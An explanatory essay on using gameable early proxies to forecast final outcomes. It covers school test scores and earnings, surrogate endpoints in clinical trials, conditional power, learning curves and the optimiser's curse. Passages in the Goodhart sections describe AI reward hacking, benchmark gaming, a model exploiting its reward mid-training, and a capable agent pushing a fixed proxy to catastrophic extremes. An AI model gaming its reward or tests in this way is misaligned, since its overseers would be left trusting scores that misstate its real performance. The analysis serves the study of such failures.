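# Early Proxy Measures as Forecasts of Final Outcomes When the Proxy Can Be Gamed

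## What an early proxy is and how it can be gamed

An early proxy is a measure that people use when they have to make a decision before they can know the result they care about. Doctors watch a patient's cholesterol because heart disease takes decades to appear. Colleges look at school grades, employers look at probation reviews, and AI developers test a new model before they sell it. A proxy can forecast the result well for years and then fail once someone has a reason to raise it.

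Suppose an education department wants to know whether a high school raises its pupils' earnings as adults. Those earnings will not settle until the pupils are about 30, but the department has to decide about money and staff this year, when all it has is test scores. The test scores are the early proxy. Adult earnings are the final outcome, meaning the result the decision-maker cares about.

Mbekeani, Papay and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding High Schools' Effects on Longer-Term Outcomes*, found that high schools' effects on test scores predicted their effects on later earnings only modestly. They studied pupils who entered 258 Massachusetts public high schools between 2002 and 2006, and estimated each school's effect by comparing pupils who had looked alike in 8th grade. A school's effect on 10th-grade test scores had a correlation of 0.29 with its effect on earnings at about age 30,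 where 0 would mean no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Schools that did one standard deviation better on test scores raised earnings by about 3%, though the paper's introduction gives 1.5%.

A school's effect on how many pupils planned to attend a four-year college was a much better proxy. Its correlation with the school's effect on earnings was 0.84. That figure may be too high, since it includes a correction for measurement error and the effect on college plans was the least stable from one year's intake to the next. A bigger problem for a department that wants to use this proxy is that pupils reported their plans on a questionnaire when schools had little to gain from the answers. If the department began to rank schools by those answers, a principal could give a talk encouraging college the week before and raise the number without sending one more pupil there.

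That would be gaming, which means raising the proxy without raising the final outcome to match. The optimisation pressure on a proxy is how hard people, selection or training push it upwards. Test scores in Massachusetts were already under some pressure because state and federal accountability rules relied on them, while the questionnaire was under almost none. The two correlations therefore come from different conditions, and nobody knows how much of the 0.84 would remain after a few years of league tables. Mbekeani and colleagues leave it to future research to find measures that are hard to manipulate.

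### Forecasting, selecting and rewarding

The department can use the same test score in three ways, and the pressure on the score grows from one to the next.

A statistician might use each school's score only to forecast what its pupils will probably earn, then file the forecast away. No school gains or loses anything from the forecast, so no school behaves differently. The forecast may still be wrong, because the score is a rough measure or because the labour market changes, but making it has not made it less accurate.

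The department can also use the scores to choose which options continue, for example by keeping the twenty teaching programmes with the best results and closing the rest. This puts pressure on the scores even if nobody changes their behaviour in response. The top twenty will include a disproportionate number of programmes that had a lucky year, and the department will never find out what pupils in the closed programmes would have earned. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) gives the example of colleges that admit by grades. Pupils who take easier classes get higher grades, so a college may end up with pupils who care more about grades than about learning, even though no pupil has changed their behaviour because of the rule.

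Finally, the department can reward the people it measures, which gives them a reason to try to change the number. Manheim imagines a teacher who correctly notices that pupils who ask questions learn more, and who announces that part of each pupil's mark will depend on how many questions they ask. Pupils then start asking questions just to raise their marks, and the lesson suffers.

Selecting people by a proxy tends to turn into rewarding them for scoring well on it. Once pupils know that colleges admit by grades, a college place becomes a reward for high grades, and pupils can raise their grades by choosing easier courses. Selection avoids this problem only while the people being selected do not know the rule, do not care about the result or cannot influence it.

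AI developers use proxies in all three ways. During training, a program repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside a model, first to make it predict text better and later to make its answers earn a higher reward, which is a score the training system gives each answer. The developer then tests the model on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, and uses the results to help decide whether to release it to customers or the public.

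Both the reward and the benchmark are proxies. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes how developers, lacking a direct measure of what they want, build the reward from human annotations, labels from other AI models or programs that check answers. According to *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), a benchmark is valid only while its scores correlate with the ability its makers meant to detect. That correlation weakens when developers train on data that includes the test questions, publish only their better results or tune a model to its raters' tastes.

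### Four reasons why a forecast misses

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts these failures into four kinds by mechanism: regressional (noise), extremal (extreme scores), causal (an intervention that moves only the proxy) and adversarial (deliberate gaming).

A school's score depends partly on its quality and partly on luck, or noise, so choosing schools with high scores also selects for luck. Suppose that quality and luck are independent, vary equally across schools, and each follow a bell curve. A school that scores ten points above average is then, on average, only five points better. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that this happens with any inexact measure. Noise is also the mildest of the four, because schools with high scores are still better than the average school, just by less than their scores suggest.

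The old relation between proxy and outcome may also not hold at extreme scores. Sometimes the forecaster learned it from a narrow range in which a curve looked like a straight line, and sometimes a different process takes over at the extremes. Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind gauges that read too low once the wind exceeds what the instrument can bear, so a forecast of storm damage based on the gauge goes wrong in the strongest storms. Similarly, if a school's scores are far above any in the old data, those data offer little help in telling whether the school is excellent or has dropped every subject that the state does not test.

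An intervention can change the proxy without changing the final outcome, even if nobody cheats. A teacher who trains pupils in general test-taking skills raises their marks on two different tests, and the marks on one test then predict the marks on the other less accurately. Education Next's *Evidence for the Disconnect* compares schools with medicine, where some drugs lower cholesterol without lowering deaths from heart disease. A condition that statisticians call surrogacy would rule out such cases. It holds when, once the proxy is known, knowing the treatment as well does not improve the forecast of the final outcome.

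A school test score adds together skills of unequal value, so it can rise without much improvement in the final outcome. In *The Anatomy of a High-Return Question*, Moreno-Medina, Nielsen and Rodriguez weighted over 3,500 test questions by how well each predicted adult earnings in Texas, and the ranking of pupils changed substantially. A school could therefore teach honestly and still do little for its pupils' earnings if it gained its points on the questions that matter least for pay. A program can also raise earnings without raising scores. Mbekeani and colleagues cite an earlier study of Career Academies, high schools that combine academic and technical courses. The study found that the academies raised later earnings by 11% but had no measurable effect on test scores. A department that looked only at scores would have seen no reason to keep them.

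Deliberate gaming happens when the people being measured have aims of their own. In an experiment in Texarkana, in the United States, in about 1970, the organisers agreed to pay outside contractors according to pupils' gains on achievement tests. The contractors taught the pupils the answers to questions on the final test. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish this kind of case, in which the decision-maker creates the motive by offering a reward, from a second kind. In the second, someone who already has a motive sees which measure the decision-maker selects on and acts so that the selection serves their own ends.

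Only deliberate gaming requires an agent with motives. Noise and extreme scores can cause problems through selection alone. Problems caused by an intervention require someone to intervene, but that can be the department itself, acting with good intentions. A proxy can even inflate steadily, in a way that looks very much like cheating, without anyone cheating. In the University of Bonn's *What do peacock's feathers have to do with test scores in education?* (2023), the neuroscientist Oliver Braganza gives the example of peahens, which preferred males with large tails. Large tails may at first have been a useful sign of a fit male, but the peahens' preference made tails grow until the burden of carrying them outweighed the gain in mates.

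AI training can work like the peacock's tail. Adjusting a model towards higher reward favours whatever earns the reward, whether or not the model has anything that could be called an aim, so the definition of gaming given above leaves out intent. A forecaster still has to identify the cause, because the remedies differ. Averaging three years of scores reduces the effect of luck but does not address contractors who teach the answers.

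### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

The best-known statement of the problem comes from central banking. "Any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse", the British economist Charles Goodhart wrote, "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes." He was commenting on recent monetary policy in *Problems of Monetary Management: The U.K. Experience*, a paper for a conference in Sydney in July 1975. In the early 1970s central banks had begun trying to control inflation by controlling the quantity of money. Each country chose the measure of money that had until then had the most stable relation to incomes. By 1975 many of these relations had broken down, and the breakdown seemed worst for the measures that the banks had chosen.

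*What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) gives the example of wedding rings. Ring sales in April predict weddings in June, and perhaps births a year or so later. But a government that restricted ring sales to slow population growth would be disappointed, because couples can marry without rings and have children without marrying.

Most people now quote a shorter version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." FORRT's *Goodhart's Law*, an entry in a glossary of open research, traces this wording to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who used it when discussing examination performance in *Improving ratings*, her 1997 article on the auditing of British universities. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) credits Keith Hoskin with the rewording in 1996 and Strathern with making it popular. The shorter version is a bolder claim because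 it covers any target and allows no exceptions, whereas Goodhart described a tendency, and only in regularities that an authority tries to use for control.

Campbell's law comes from the social scientist Donald Campbell, who according to Manheim seems to have seen the problem before Goodhart did. As Manheim and Garrabrant quote it, the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more it will attract "corruption pressures" and tend to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". The claim about distorting social processes goes beyond Goodhart. A school that drills its pupils on test questions spoils the test as a measure, and also uses up time it could have spent teaching them.

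All of these laws are warnings, and none specifies when the trouble will start, how large it will be or what conditions will cause it. In the encyclopedia entry *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart describes his 1975 remark as a "humorous, throwaway line" based on "some limited empirical observation" and no deeper analysis. An education department that pays for test scores needs to know whether its correlation of 0.29 will fall to 0.25 or vanish, and it can't learn that from these laws.

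The effect of pressure on a proxy varies. *What do changes in state NAEP scores imply* examines whether rising scores on the main national test in the United States went with higher earnings later or came from teaching to the test. In states where 8th-grade maths scores rose more, the same children later earned more, by 6% to 8% for each standard deviation. That is about two thirds of the link that earlier research found by comparing individuals at one time. Most of the relation therefore survived, but NAEP does not score individual schools, and teachers have less reason to game it than their own state's test. Braganza likewise told the University of Bonn that pressure on a proxy need not make it useless.

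*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) concludes that people should check a proxy under the pressure it will face in use, because a positive correlation in old data does not show that maximizing the proxy will also maximize the goal. Theorists have tried to specify the conditions under which Goodhart's law holds. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that when very large gaps between measure and goal are common enough, pushing the measure further can be useless or harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi add a benign case, in which the correlation fades away among the highest scores but the goal keeps rising.

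*Goodhart's law and machine learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) calculates how large a forecast's error becomes when people manipulate its input data, and shows how to build a forecast that withstands the manipulation in some cases. The method requires the forecaster to know how much money or effort the manipulation takes. Few education departments would know this for a principal trying to add a point to the school's average.

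## Methods for forecasting a final outcome from interim data

To estimate how much a new programme will add to its pupils' later earnings, a statistician has to combine their test scores with older records of other people's scores and adult earnings. A correlation between scores and earnings is not enough on its own. The estimate is reliable only if the old relation between scores and earnings also holds for the new pupils, and gaming tends to distort that relation.

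### The Prentice criterion

Medical researchers call an early proxy in a clinical trial a surrogate endpoint. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, argued that a measure qualifies only if testing a treatment's effect on it supports a valid conclusion about whether the treatment affects the final outcome. Correlation with the outcome is not enough. What statisticians now call the Prentice criterion requires that patients with the same surrogate readings so far face the same risk of the final outcome, whichever treatment they received. The surrogate must also carry some information about that risk.

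The criterion is hard to meet. Researchers who wanted to judge breast cancer screening before enough women had died considered counting diagnoses of "advanced" cancer instead of deaths. Prentice pointed out that the definition of "advanced" would have to be wide enough that cancers outside it almost never kill, since otherwise screening could prevent deaths without changing the count. But widening the definition makes it harder to meet a second requirement, that women with an advanced cancer face the same risk of death whether or not they had attended screening.

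A surrogate is also valid only for comparing particular treatments. Blood pressure may be a good surrogate for heart disease when comparing two blood-pressure drugs, but probably not when comparing cholesterol drugs. Prentice adds that the criterion is likely to fail if a new treatment improves the surrogate through a mechanism unrelated to the disease. Similarly, coaching pupils in exam technique can raise their maths scores without improving their maths. A test score might therefore be a valid surrogate for comparing two maths curricula but a poor one for comparing a curriculum with a coaching course.

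*Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, a guideline for trial designers, describes the Prentice criteria as important in concept but of limited use in practice. One difficulty is that checking them requires data on the treatment, the surrogate and the final outcome for the same people, and anyone who has those data for a new treatment no longer needs a forecast.

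### The surrogate index

Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, get round the lack of final outcomes by combining two groups of people. For an older group, the statistician has early measures and final outcomes, but no record of who received the treatment. For the people in a new experiment, the statistician knows who received the treatment and has their early measures, but their final outcomes lie years away. Let S stand for the early measures, X for characteristics that people had before the treatment, such as family income, and Y for the final outcome. The forecast then takes three steps:

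1. In the older group, estimate E[Y | S, X], the average final outcome among people with given early measures and characteristics. This is the surrogate index.
2. In the new experiment, use that formula to calculate a predicted final outcome for each person.
3. Subtract the control group's average prediction from the treated group's. The difference is the forecast effect of the treatment.

Suppose that in the older data each extra point in maths is associated with 60 more in annual earnings, and each extra point in reading with 40 more. A programme that adds 3 points in maths and 2 in reading then has a forecast effect of 260 a year. The weights come from the older data, so officials do not have to decide how much a point in reading matters.

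The forecast is right on average under three assumptions. First, the treatment must be unconfounded, meaning that among people with the same characteristics, those who received it would have fared no better or worse without it than those who did not receive it. Random assignment ensures this. Second, surrogacy must hold for the early measures and characteristics taken together. Third, the two groups must be comparable, meaning that people with the same early measures and characteristics have the same distribution of final outcomes in both. Comparability also requires the new early measures to fall within the range of the old ones.

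Nobody can test surrogacy from these two groups alone. A test would compare the earnings of treated and untreated people with the same scores, but the older records don't include treatments and the new experiment doesn't include earnings. Even a formula that fits the older data perfectly is no evidence for surrogacy, because the fit shows only how earnings vary with scores. Athey and colleagues could test the assumption in a California job-training experiment only because they already had nine years of results.

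Using several early measures makes surrogacy more plausible. Athey and colleagues give the example of online adverts. If the older data come from informative adverts, people who click are more likely to buy. A clickbait advert gets many clicks from people with no interest in the product, so a forecast based on clicks alone will be too high. Adding the time people spend on the website should reduce the error, and Athey and colleagues expect several tests to help in the same way against teaching to the test. This works only if gaming doesn't affect all of the measures, and schools can coach for every test if the department rewards them for every test.

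### How coaching distorts the forecast

Suppose a department assigns pupils at random to a new programme, and the programme raises their scores by 5 points. In past data, each point is associated with an extra 100 a year in later earnings, so the department forecasts a gain of 500 a year. But 3 of the 5 points come from coaching in exam technique, which adds nothing to earnings, so the programme will raise earnings by only 200 a year.

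The forecast fails because only pupils in the programme received coaching, which breaks surrogacy. Suppose a programme pupil and a control pupil both score 70. The programme pupil would have scored 67 without the coaching, and so will earn about 300 a year less than the control pupil. Knowing a pupil's group therefore improves the forecast, which should not happen under surrogacy. Strictly speaking, comparability also fails if no one in the older data had coaching, because pupils who score 70 in the new experiment earn less on average than those who scored 70 in the older data. But the control pupils still earn what the older data predict.

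Now suppose the department announces that it will rank all schools by score, and every school starts coaching. Pupils with the same score can again expect the same earnings whichever group they are in, so surrogacy may hold. But comparability fails, because a score of 70 now goes with lower earnings than it did in the older data.

How much coaching distorts the forecast depends on which pupils it helps. If it adds 3 points to every pupil's score, the department will overestimate each pupil's earnings by 300 a year, but the error cancels out when it subtracts one group's predicted earnings from the other's, so the forecast of the programme's effect is still right. The error does not cancel if coaching helps strong pupils more than weak ones. Each extra point might then correspond to only 60 a year in extra earnings, and a programme that adds 5 points would raise earnings by 300 a year rather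 than the 500 in the forecast.

Athey and colleagues derive formulas for both kinds of error. If surrogacy fails and the final outcome can take any value, the data are consistent with an effect of any size. The statistician can narrow the range only by assuming a limit on how much earnings differ between treated and untreated people with the same early measures. If that limit is 300 and comparability holds, the forecast is off by at most 300. The limit has to come from outside the data, for example from someone who knows how many points a coaching course can add.

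### The surrogate paradox

Coaching can also do harm. If it takes up so much lesson time that pupils lose a point's worth of real skill while their scores rise by 5, the forecast is a gain of 500 but the actual result is a loss of 100. Chen, Geng and Jia (2007), in *Criteria for surrogate end points*, called this the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment improves a proxy that is positively associated with the outcome, yet makes the outcome worse.

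In a well-known medical case, patients with a certain kind of irregular heartbeat were more likely to die of heart disease, and a drug reduced these irregular heartbeats. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* recounts that regulators approved the drug and that later trials found it significantly increased the risk of cardiac death.

*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* lists three questions Tyler VanderWeele proposed for judging the danger that a proxy will mislead. Could the treatment harm the final outcome by a route that bypasses the proxy? Could the proxy and the outcome be correlated only because something else affects both? Could the treatment change the proxy in one group of people while the proxy affects the outcome in a different group?

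A direct harm can be hard to see because it may grow along with the benefit. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* considers a cancer drug whose risk of lethal toxicity rises in proportion to its benefit through the surrogate. Patients with better surrogate readings would still generally live longer, but improving the reading with this drug might not lengthen their lives.

A common cause of the proxy and the final outcome can mislead a forecaster even when the treatment works entirely through the proxy. Bibaut, Kallus and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Term Causal Inference with Imperfect Surrogates using Many Weak Experiments*, give the example of a streaming service that wants to know whether a new feature will keep subscribers. People with more free time watch more and are also more likely to stay. Among people who watch ten hours a week, some with the feature watch that much because of it, while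 those without it tend to have more free time and so are more likely to stay. Surrogacy therefore fails, and a forecast based on viewing hours will be too high.

The full paradox can occur at the same service if the feature affects subscribers differently. Suppose half of them would stay with or without the feature, and it makes them watch 4 hours more. The other half are close to leaving, and the feature makes them watch 1 hour less and lowers the share of them who stay by 5 percentage points. Average viewing rises by 1.5 hours, while the share of all subscribers who stay falls by 2.5 points.

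Companies that have run many experiments can reduce the problem of common causes by checking whether past features that raised viewing also kept more subscribers, rather than comparing people who watch a lot with people who watch a little. Random assignment balances free time between the groups on average, but in a small experiment one group may happen to have more of it, and that group will both watch more and stay longer. To address this, Bibaut and colleagues randomly split each experimental group into parts and measure viewing in one part and retention in another, so that the chance errors are no longer correlated. The new feature still has to affect retention through the same measures as the old ones did, and a feature that automatically starts the next episode while the viewer is asleep might not.

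*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) lists three conditions that together rule out the paradox: people with a higher proxy tend to have better outcomes, the treatment shifts the whole distribution of the proxy upwards, and treated people do at least as well as untreated people with the same proxy. The last condition fails in the coaching example because programme pupils earn 300 less than control pupils with the same score. But the programme that truly adds 200 does no harm, so a failed condition does not prove that the paradox has occurred.

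Hsiao, Tian and Parast (2025), in *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox*, point out a more serious limitation. Researchers can check such conditions only in an old study that measured the final outcome, and the check protects a new study only if the relation between proxy and outcome has stayed exactly the same, which they think is unlikely. They generate many altered versions of the old study's relation and calculate the treatment effect in the new study under each. If even slight changes often turn a benefit into harm, the forecast is fragile. Here too, researchers have to decide how large a change to consider, and an old study in which nobody had a reason to game the proxy gives little guidance on that.

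### Conditional power in trials monitored midway

Sometimes the forecaster already has final outcomes for some participants. A committee monitoring a clinical trial, for example, may have results for half the patients and want to know whether the finished trial is likely to show a benefit. If the chance is very low, the committee can recommend stopping the trial for futility, which spares patients and saves money.

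Conditional power is the probability that the finished trial will show a statistically significant benefit, given the results so far and an assumption about the rest. Trials usually measure this with a z-score, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error, and a final z-score above 1.96 commonly counts as significant. Ortega-Villa, Grieco and colleagues (2025), in *Futility Monitoring in Clinical Trials*, give the formula

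conditional power = Φ( (b + θ(1 − t) − 1.96) / √(1 − t) )

Here t is the share of the trial's information collected so far, and b is the current z-score multiplied by √t, which is the contribution of the data so far. θ is the z-score the whole trial would produce on average, so it depends on how well the treatment works. The remaining patients are expected to add θ(1 − t), with a spread of √(1 − t) due to chance. Φ converts the result into a probability using the bell curve.

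Suppose half of the data are in and the z-score is 1.5. Then b is 1.5 × √0.5, or about 1.06. If the trend persists, the second half will add another 1.06 on average, giving an expected final z-score of 2.12, which is 0.16 above the threshold of 1.96. Random variation in the second half has a standard deviation of 0.71, so the chance of ending above the threshold is about 59%.

The answer depends heavily on the assumption that the trend persists. With the same interim data, the conditional power is about 85% if the treatment works as well as the planners hoped when they designed the trial to have a 90% chance of success, and about 10% if the remaining patients get no benefit.

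Ortega-Villa and colleagues advise committees to use the planned effect for the main calculation, because early trends are noisy. They consider a trial that would normally miss a real effect 10% of the time. If the committee looks at the data six times and stops whenever conditional power under the current trend falls below 20%, the trial misses a real effect about 31% of the time. If the committee instead calculates conditional power under the planned effect, the same threshold raises the figure to at most 12.5%, however often the committee looks.

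In March 2011, the monitoring board of the lung cancer trial LUME-Lung 2 recommended that it stop enrolling patients. Just under half of the planned data were in, and conditional power under the current trend was about 10%. But when researchers analysed the results in 2012, they found that the drug had significantly delayed disease progression or death. Ortega-Villa and colleagues calculate that conditional power under the planned effect had been 62% at the time of the decision. The reversal may have been due to chance, or to the interim analysis using the investigators' own assessments of progression while the final one used a central review.

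Statisticians do not agree on which assumption to use about the remaining data. *A retrospective analysis of conditional power assumptions in clinical trials* suggests considering the current trend when deciding whether to stop a trial early for futility, once about 30% of participants have been followed up. Using the current trend stops more trials of both ineffective and effective treatments, so the choice depends partly on whether it is worse to continue a trial of an ineffective treatment or to stop a trial of an effective one.

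A compromise is to average conditional power over a range of plausible effects, weighted by how likely each is given the data so far. In *Dual-Criterion Approach Incorporating Historical Information to Seek Accelerated Approval*, Ratta, Saint-Hilary and colleagues (2026) combine such a forecast with a surrogate, disease progression. Under their proposal, a cancer drug's maker would request early approval only if the drug delays progression and the deaths so far make a later finding of longer survival likely enough. This would make early approval harder to get for a drug that slows tumours without helping patients live longer.

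Conditional power does not by itself protect against gaming, because it forecasts a later value of the same measure. If doctors know who received the drug and rate those patients too generously, they will probably do the same in the second half of the trial. A forecast that the trial will succeed could then be accurate even if the drug does nothing.

### Learning-curve extrapolation

AI developers often train many versions of a model with different settings and cannot afford to finish them all. They can forecast each version's final performance from its learning curve, which tracks performance during training. *Efficient Hyperparameter Search for Non-Stationary Model Training* (2025) describes two ways to do this. The developer can assume that recent performance is a good guide to final performance, or can fit a curve to the results so far and extend it to the end of training.

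A common choice of curve for a training run's error is E + A/D^α, where D is the fraction of training completed and the developer estimates E, A and α for each run. A run with the lower error partway through training can finish with the higher error. Suppose that one run's error follows 2 + 0.5/√D and another's follows 2.7 + 0.1/√D. A quarter of the way through, their errors are 3.0 and 2.9, but at the end they are 2.5 and 2.8.

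Fitting a curve does not always help. *Scaling with Collapse* (2025) found that picking the run with the lowest current error worked well very early in training but was worse than extrapolation for most of it. *When does a network's training history predict its future learning* (2026) notes that simple predictors based on early values can be competitive with more elaborate ones at some computing budgets. Extrapolation also depends on the same factors shaping the curve throughout training. If a model starts exploiting its reward halfway through, a curve fitted to the first half will not predict the resulting jump.

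### Selective observation

Most developers who forecast from learning curves do so to stop weak runs early. In successive halving, for instance, they train many candidates briefly, drop the weakest, train the rest for longer and repeat. This saves computing power but makes observation selective, because developers never see the final outcomes of the candidates they dropped based on the proxy.

Selective observation can make a useless proxy look good. Suppose a department runs 40 programmes, closes the 20 with the lowest proxy scores and later finds that 15 of the remaining 20 raised earnings. If 15 of the closed programmes would also have raised earnings, choosing 20 at random would have given the same 75% success rate on average. The department observes outcomes only for the programmes it keeps, so it never finds out when it has closed a good one.

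LUME-Lung 2 is unusual because its researchers went on to analyse the patients already enrolled. Outsiders usually cannot even check the forecast behind a decision to stop. *A systematic survey of randomised trials that stopped early* found that two thirds of the trials stopped for futility gave no statistical details to support the claim of futility.

Missing outcomes also affect the next forecast. If the department's decision depended only on the score, it can still use the programmes it kept to estimate how earnings vary with scores above the cut-off, but it has no earnings data for programmes below it. The problem is worse if officials also kept some low-scoring programmes because they had private reasons to expect good results, since those programmes would make low-scoring programmes in general look better than they are.

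AI developers can sometimes avoid the problem by letting every candidate finish once and then replaying their decisions on the recorded runs. *Nowcasting Future Performance for Population Pruning in Survival-of-the-Fittest Training* (2026) uses recorded training runs to compare rules for dropping candidates. *Empirical Gaussian Processes* (2026) tests its forecasts on LCBench, which has learning curves for 2,000 settings on each of 35 datasets. Developers can also pause weak runs instead of ending them, as in "freeze-thaw" methods such as *ICICLE* (2026), which can resume a run that started badly.

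When measuring everyone's final outcome is too expensive, a random sample can be enough. *Predictions as Surrogates* (Ji, Lei and Zrnic, 2026) studies how to correct predictions using true outcomes from a randomly chosen subset. The simplest correction adds the subset's average error (true outcome minus prediction) to the average prediction for everyone. In the coaching example, the department could follow a few hundred randomly chosen pupils from each group into adulthood. If those from the programme earn on average 300 less than predicted, while the control pupils earn as much as predicted, the estimated effect falls from 500 to 200.

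The choice of whom to follow must not depend on scores or expected results, so a department that closes programmes would have to keep a few randomly chosen low-scoring ones open. Correcting the earnings forecast would also take more than a decade. That is too late for the first decision, but the correction could improve later ones if schools have not changed how they coach by then.

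## What selecting on a proxy does to its link with the outcome

Choosing the highest score can make a forecast inaccurate even if nobody has coached pupils or altered marks. Suppose an education department tests 100 teaching programmes and keeps the one with the highest score. Each score is the programme's true quality (the final outcome the department cares about) plus an error due to luck. Quality and error are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The winning programme will score about 3.5 on average, but its true quality will average only about 1.8.

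### The best of 100

The variances of independent quantities add up, so the scores have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41.

The highest of 100 scores is below some value v only if all 100 are below v. If one score has probability F(v) of being below v, the probability for all 100 is F(v)¹⁰⁰. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, uses this to derive the average of the highest of n scores:

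expected maximum = ∫ v · n · F(v)ⁿ⁻¹ · f(v) dv

Here f is the density of a single score. For 100 draws from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the integral is about 2.51. The programmes' scores are 1.41 times as spread out, so the winner scores about 3.55.

Quality and error have the same distribution, so on average each contributes half of a score. The winner's expected quality is therefore about 1.77, and the other 1.77 of its expected score is error. If the department could see quality directly, the best of the 100 would have an average quality of 2.51.

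When the variances differ, the share of a score that reflects quality is its reliability:

reliability = variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

The department corrects the forecast by multiplying each score's distance from the average by the reliability, here 0.5, which shrinks 3.55 to 1.77. The result is the average quality of all programmes with that score. It stays correct after selection because a programme that scored 3.55 has the same expected quality whether it beat 99 others or was the only one tested. The forecast is still uncertain, because the quality of programmes with the same score has a standard deviation of about 0.71.

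Shrinking every score by the same factor leaves the ranking unchanged, so the department should still choose the top scorer. The ranking can change if some scores are more reliable than others. A small programme that scores 4 with a reliability of 0.3 has an expected quality of 1.2, while a large one that scores 2 with a reliability of 0.8 has an expected quality of 1.6.

Statisticians call this regression to the mean, and Manheim and Garrabrant call it regressional failure. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that it should not count as Goodhart's law. The objection has some force, since the proxy still identifies the best bet and only the size of the forecast is wrong. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls it the easiest kind of Goodhart failure to correct ("just use Bayes!"), but adds that the necessary calculation is often too demanding for a computer.

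Selection also weakens the correlation between score and quality among the selected programmes. Across all programmes the correlation is 0.71, but among the top 1% by score it is only about 0.3. These programmes are much better than average, but their scores are so close together that the remaining differences are mostly luck. A department that checked its test only on the programmes it had kept could wrongly conclude that the test was nearly useless.

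### The optimiser's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, describe a closely related problem in business decisions. An analyst estimates the value of several options, and the manager chooses the one with the highest estimate. Even if each estimate is right on average, the chosen option turns out worse than its estimate on average.

The chosen option's true value is no higher than the truly best option's, and its estimate is no lower. Estimate minus true value is therefore at least as large for the chosen option as for the truly best one. This difference averages zero for the truly best option, so it must average zero or more for the chosen one.

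The optimizer's curse occurs even when all the options are equally good. If the estimates have a standard deviation of 1, the highest of three is too high by 0.85 on average, and the highest of ten by 1.54. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives a figure of about 2 for 30 options. A company that tests many versions of an AI model and publishes only the best score faces the same problem.

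The disappointment is smaller when the options' true values differ, because the manager more often picks the best one. Smith and Winkler's original paper understated how much disappointment remains. In their 2007 correction, they consider three options whose true values are one standard deviation of the estimates apart. The manager picks the best option 73% of the time, and the expected disappointment is 0.54, compared with 0.22 in the original paper.

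Errors that all the options share do less damage, because selection favours options whose scores are inflated more than the others'. If the test was too easy this year, every programme's score is too high, but this does not affect which programme wins.

The winner's curse can make a useless policy look successful. Some algorithms assign each refugee to the place where a model predicts they will do best. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani et al., 2026) found that evaluations based on such models report gains of around 60% even when the true effect is zero. Studies of refugee matching have reported improvements of 22% to 75%. Those improvements may be real, but this kind of evaluation cannot establish that.

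Smith and Winkler's remedy is again to shrink the estimates, using Bayesian methods. Ben-Haim asks where the analyst would get the probability distributions this requires. Sometimes the analyst can estimate them from the scores themselves. If scores have a variance of 2 across programmes, and repeat tests show that luck accounts for 1, quality must account for the other 1. This is the idea behind hierarchical Bayesian analysis of the problem. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, credits that analysis to Smith and Winkler and to a similar paper a year later.

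### Extremal failure

Shrinking works only if score and quality are related in the same way among the top scores as in the data used to estimate the reliability, and extremal failure breaks that condition.

Suppose the department's records cover programmes that spent between one and five hours a week on test material, and those that spent more had both higher scores and better results. The department now searches thousands of designs for the highest predicted score and finds one that spends thirty hours a week on test material. Its pupils score very well but learn little beyond that material. Shrinking the score by half does not help, because the records include no programmes like this one. More records of the same kind would make the estimated reliability more precise but would not correct the mistake.

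In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove a result of this kind for AI agents that pursue a fixed proxy for what people want. Their example is an agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. An agent that acts at random is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, since it would struggle even to get a software change accepted. A highly capable agent can reach extreme outcomes that score well on the proxy but are disastrous for people. Limiting the agent's capability by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and produces valuable results.

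The proof assumes that an agent optimising an arbitrary objective would leave people far worse off than an ignorant agent would, and that the proxy contains too little information about what people want. How far the result applies to real systems depends on how well those two assumptions hold.

### Thin and heavy tails

Selection can also fail when the relation between quality and score is the same everywhere, if the error is occasionally enormous. Whether it fails depends on the tails of the quality and error distributions, meaning how quickly the probability of extreme values falls. A distribution has heavy tails if this probability eventually falls more slowly than any exponential curve. A normal distribution has thin tails.

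*When is Goodhart catastrophic* explains the difference by comparing the ways a high score can arise. If quality and error are normally distributed, a score of 6 is about 8,000 times as likely to consist of 3 points of each as of 6 points of one and none of the other, because two moderately rare events are much more likely than one extremely rare event. With heavy tails, the order can reverse. If the probability density of each is proportional to e^(−√|x|), the uneven split is nearly three times as likely as the even one. A very high score then usually comes from either exceptional quality or an exceptional error, and whichever has the heavier tail is the more likely explanation.

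*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves two results about what happens as the selection threshold t rises. Both assume that quality and error are independent.

- **Selection keeps paying** if the error's tail is thin enough that an error above t + 1 becomes vanishingly rare compared with an error above t. The expected quality of the selected programmes then rises without limit, provided that quality itself has a finite average and no upper limit.
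- **The gain vanishes** if the error has heavy tails and quality has sufficiently thinner ones. The probability of quality above t, multiplied by t raised to some power greater than 1, must become negligible compared with the probability of an error above t. When the sum of two such errors is huge, one of them almost always accounts for nearly all of it. The expected quality of the selected programmes then returns to the average of all programmes.

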